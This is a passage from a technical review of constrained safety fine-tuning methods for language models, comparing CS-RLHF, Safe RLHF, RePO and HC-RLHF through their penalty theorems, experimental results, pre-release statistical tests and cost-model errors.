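| CS-RLHF | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The hinge raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. Switching to the new cost model raised the share by 14 points under the learned multiplier and by 24 points under the hinge. The ordering was the same on prompts from the paper's own test set.

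This is the best available evidence for a fixed hinge in language models, but the results appear to come from one training run per combination, and a difference of 10.5 points on 200 prompts is only about twice its standard error. The test also does not isolate the shape of the penalty. The hinge had a weight of 20, and the typical size of the learned multiplier is unknown, so the hinge may have done better only because its weight was larger. Training on a fixed weighted sum with the same weight would show whether it did. The two cost models also use different units, because Safe RLHF's scores have no upper bound, so a weight of 20 does not impose the same penalty in both.

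In a separate human evaluation on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Pandit and colleagues also report that CS-RLHF gave about twice as many safe responses as GPT-5 on 40 jailbreak prompts. The two models' training differs in many ways, so this comparison doesn't test the penalty. The labelling rule also treats any information with possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which favors a model trained on the same rule.

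CS-RLHF can also apply its penalty when the model is in use. It samples ten responses to a prompt, reduces each response's reward by $\kappa$ times its excess over the limit, and returns the response with the highest score. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 when the same procedure used responses from the Safe RLHF model. A simpler rule, which needs no penalty weight, would discard every response over the limit and return the most helpful of the rest.

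### Penalizing each unsafe response

A limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, and the signed scores of Safe RLHF make this worse. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses with costs of $-10$ and 5. Their average is below zero, although one response is harmful. If costs instead lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.4, a perfectly safe response can offset at most 0.4 of another response's cost.

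Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) was compared with Safe RLHF by fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, for which the model's average cost at the start was above, near and below the limit of zero. Each experiment was run with five seeds. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, but only a few were with RePO. A limit on average cost permits unsafe responses if safer ones offset them, so Safe RLHF had not failed at its stated task. The unsafe responses were counted using the same kind of cost score that RePO trains against, so the count measures how well each method lowers that score.

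RePO replaces the cost with its positive part, $\max(0, c)$, and penalizes the average of that. Its theorem states that the strict problem, in which every response must have a cost of at most zero, is equivalent to

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, c)].$$

If a policy gives any unsafe response positive probability, the inner maximum over the penalty weight is infinite, so the outer minimization never selects that policy. Like the theorem of Pandit and colleagues, this result holds for network policies without assuming convexity. But the proof requires that the weight can grow without limit, so the result gives no finite weight above which the penalty is exact.

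The KL term rules out a finite threshold whenever the reference model can produce an unsafe response, because the best policy under any finite weight multiplies that response's reference probability by a positive number. The remaining probability can be tiny. In the example of compliance and refusal, the model complies about once in 22,000 responses at a weight of 2. Mildly unsafe responses are harder to remove. At the same weight, the penalty lowers the probability of a response with a cost of 0.01 by only 18% relative to that of a safe response with the same reward.

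Peng and colleagues note that strict limits usually violate the Slater condition, so the theory behind learned multipliers doesn't apply. Their penalty weight can only rise, because the positive part of the cost is never negative. They cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the smaller Llama3.2-3B, so the trained policy comes from a finite penalty. In each batch, the algorithm trains the policy on reward alone for safe responses and on a mixture of reward and cost for unsafe ones. It uses actual costs to decide which responses are safe, because advantages only compare responses with each other.

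| Model and method | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was safer in every comparison, and its average helpfulness score rose slightly while Safe RLHF's fell. Peng and colleagues call this an ablation of the rectified cost, but the runs differed in more than the cost. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and on Alpaca-7B the baseline was a model its developers had already released.

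### Testing the trained model before release

Penalty theorems describe the best policy, and training may not find it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, avoid this problem by testing whatever model training produces. Their method, HC-RLHF, dates from June 2025 and works in two stages:

1. It trains the policy with a learned multiplier under a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. This makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows.
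2. It runs the model on prompts held out from training and computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model.

By their theorem, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, which the designer chooses. The theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, but a version based on Hoeffding's inequality drops this assumption when costs are bounded. The proof doesn't depend on how training went, so it doesn't require a penalty weight, duality or convergence. The same test could be used on a model trained with a fixed hinge.

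When the held-out set is large, the test's bound is close to the measured average cost. With 4,000 responses, $\delta = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 10, it is only 0.2 higher. As printed, the algorithm compares the average cost with zero, whatever the limit, so a designer who sets a negative limit has to subtract it from the cost first.

Chittepu and colleagues trained 30 models from Qwen2-1.5B, with $\delta = 0.1$, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. The runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF and with HC-RLHF, once at each of five limits from 0 to $-12$. The Safe RLHF models exceeded the two strictest limits, $-9$ and $-12$,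 while the HC-RLHF models met all five.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, and only when users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Errors in the cost model

Every method above limits the score of a learned cost model $\hat c$, while the designer cares about the true harm $c$. For any policy,

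$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c - \hat c].$$

A penalty or a test controls only the first term on the right. The second is the cost model's error on the responses that the trained policy gives, and these can differ greatly from the responses on which the cost model learned. If the error has mean square $\varepsilon$ under the reference model, then for a given prompt

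$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[c - \hat c]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}}.$$

The sum measures how much the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Pandit and colleagues use the same quantity to bound the loss from imperfect scores when choosing among sampled responses. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 and the policy always gives a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time. The sum is then 100, and the error on that response can be as large as 1. The KL term therefore also helps keep the cost model's scores meaningful.

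Of 1,000 CS-RLHF responses, the method's own cost model marked 898 as safe, but a human expert judged 56 of those unsafe. Even if such a model marked all of a policy's responses as safe, about 6% of them could still be harmful. Raising the penalty weight would not help, because the penalty does not apply to responses the model marks as safe.

Cost models also flag safe responses as harmful. On 1,000 labelled examples, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own model, trained on the same data, flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones. They attribute these errors partly to keywords. For example, Safe RLHF's cost model gave a high harm score to a response that declined to explain how to pick a lock. When a cost model makes many such errors, the penalty pushes the policy away from harmless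 answers.

They also blame the use of rankings, but this part of their argument is weaker. They calculate that with five responses to a prompt, the ten pairwise rankings outweigh the five safety labels and push a safe response over the boundary. But the loss in Safe RLHF includes both responses' labels for every pair it ranks, so the number of labels grows as fast as the number of rankings. Counted this way, the safe response in their example scores about $-0.45$ and stays on the safe side.

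The size of the false-alarm problem is also uncertain. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 9.4% of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues found that the released cost model marked 90.6% of that model's responses as safe. The prompts differed, but a gap this wide suggests the two groups also used different score scales or cut-offs.

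A more basic problem with HC-RLHF is that Chittepu and colleagues train its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. A ranking loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of zero therefore does not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a certificate that the average score is below zero does not bound the amount of harm.

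A designer could have people, rather than the cost model, label the held-out responses in the final test. If 230 randomly chosen responses contain no harmful one, the designer can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of the language model's responses to such prompts are harmful. The cost model would still shape training, so its errors could make the language model worse or cause it to fail the test, but they could not make a harmful model pass.
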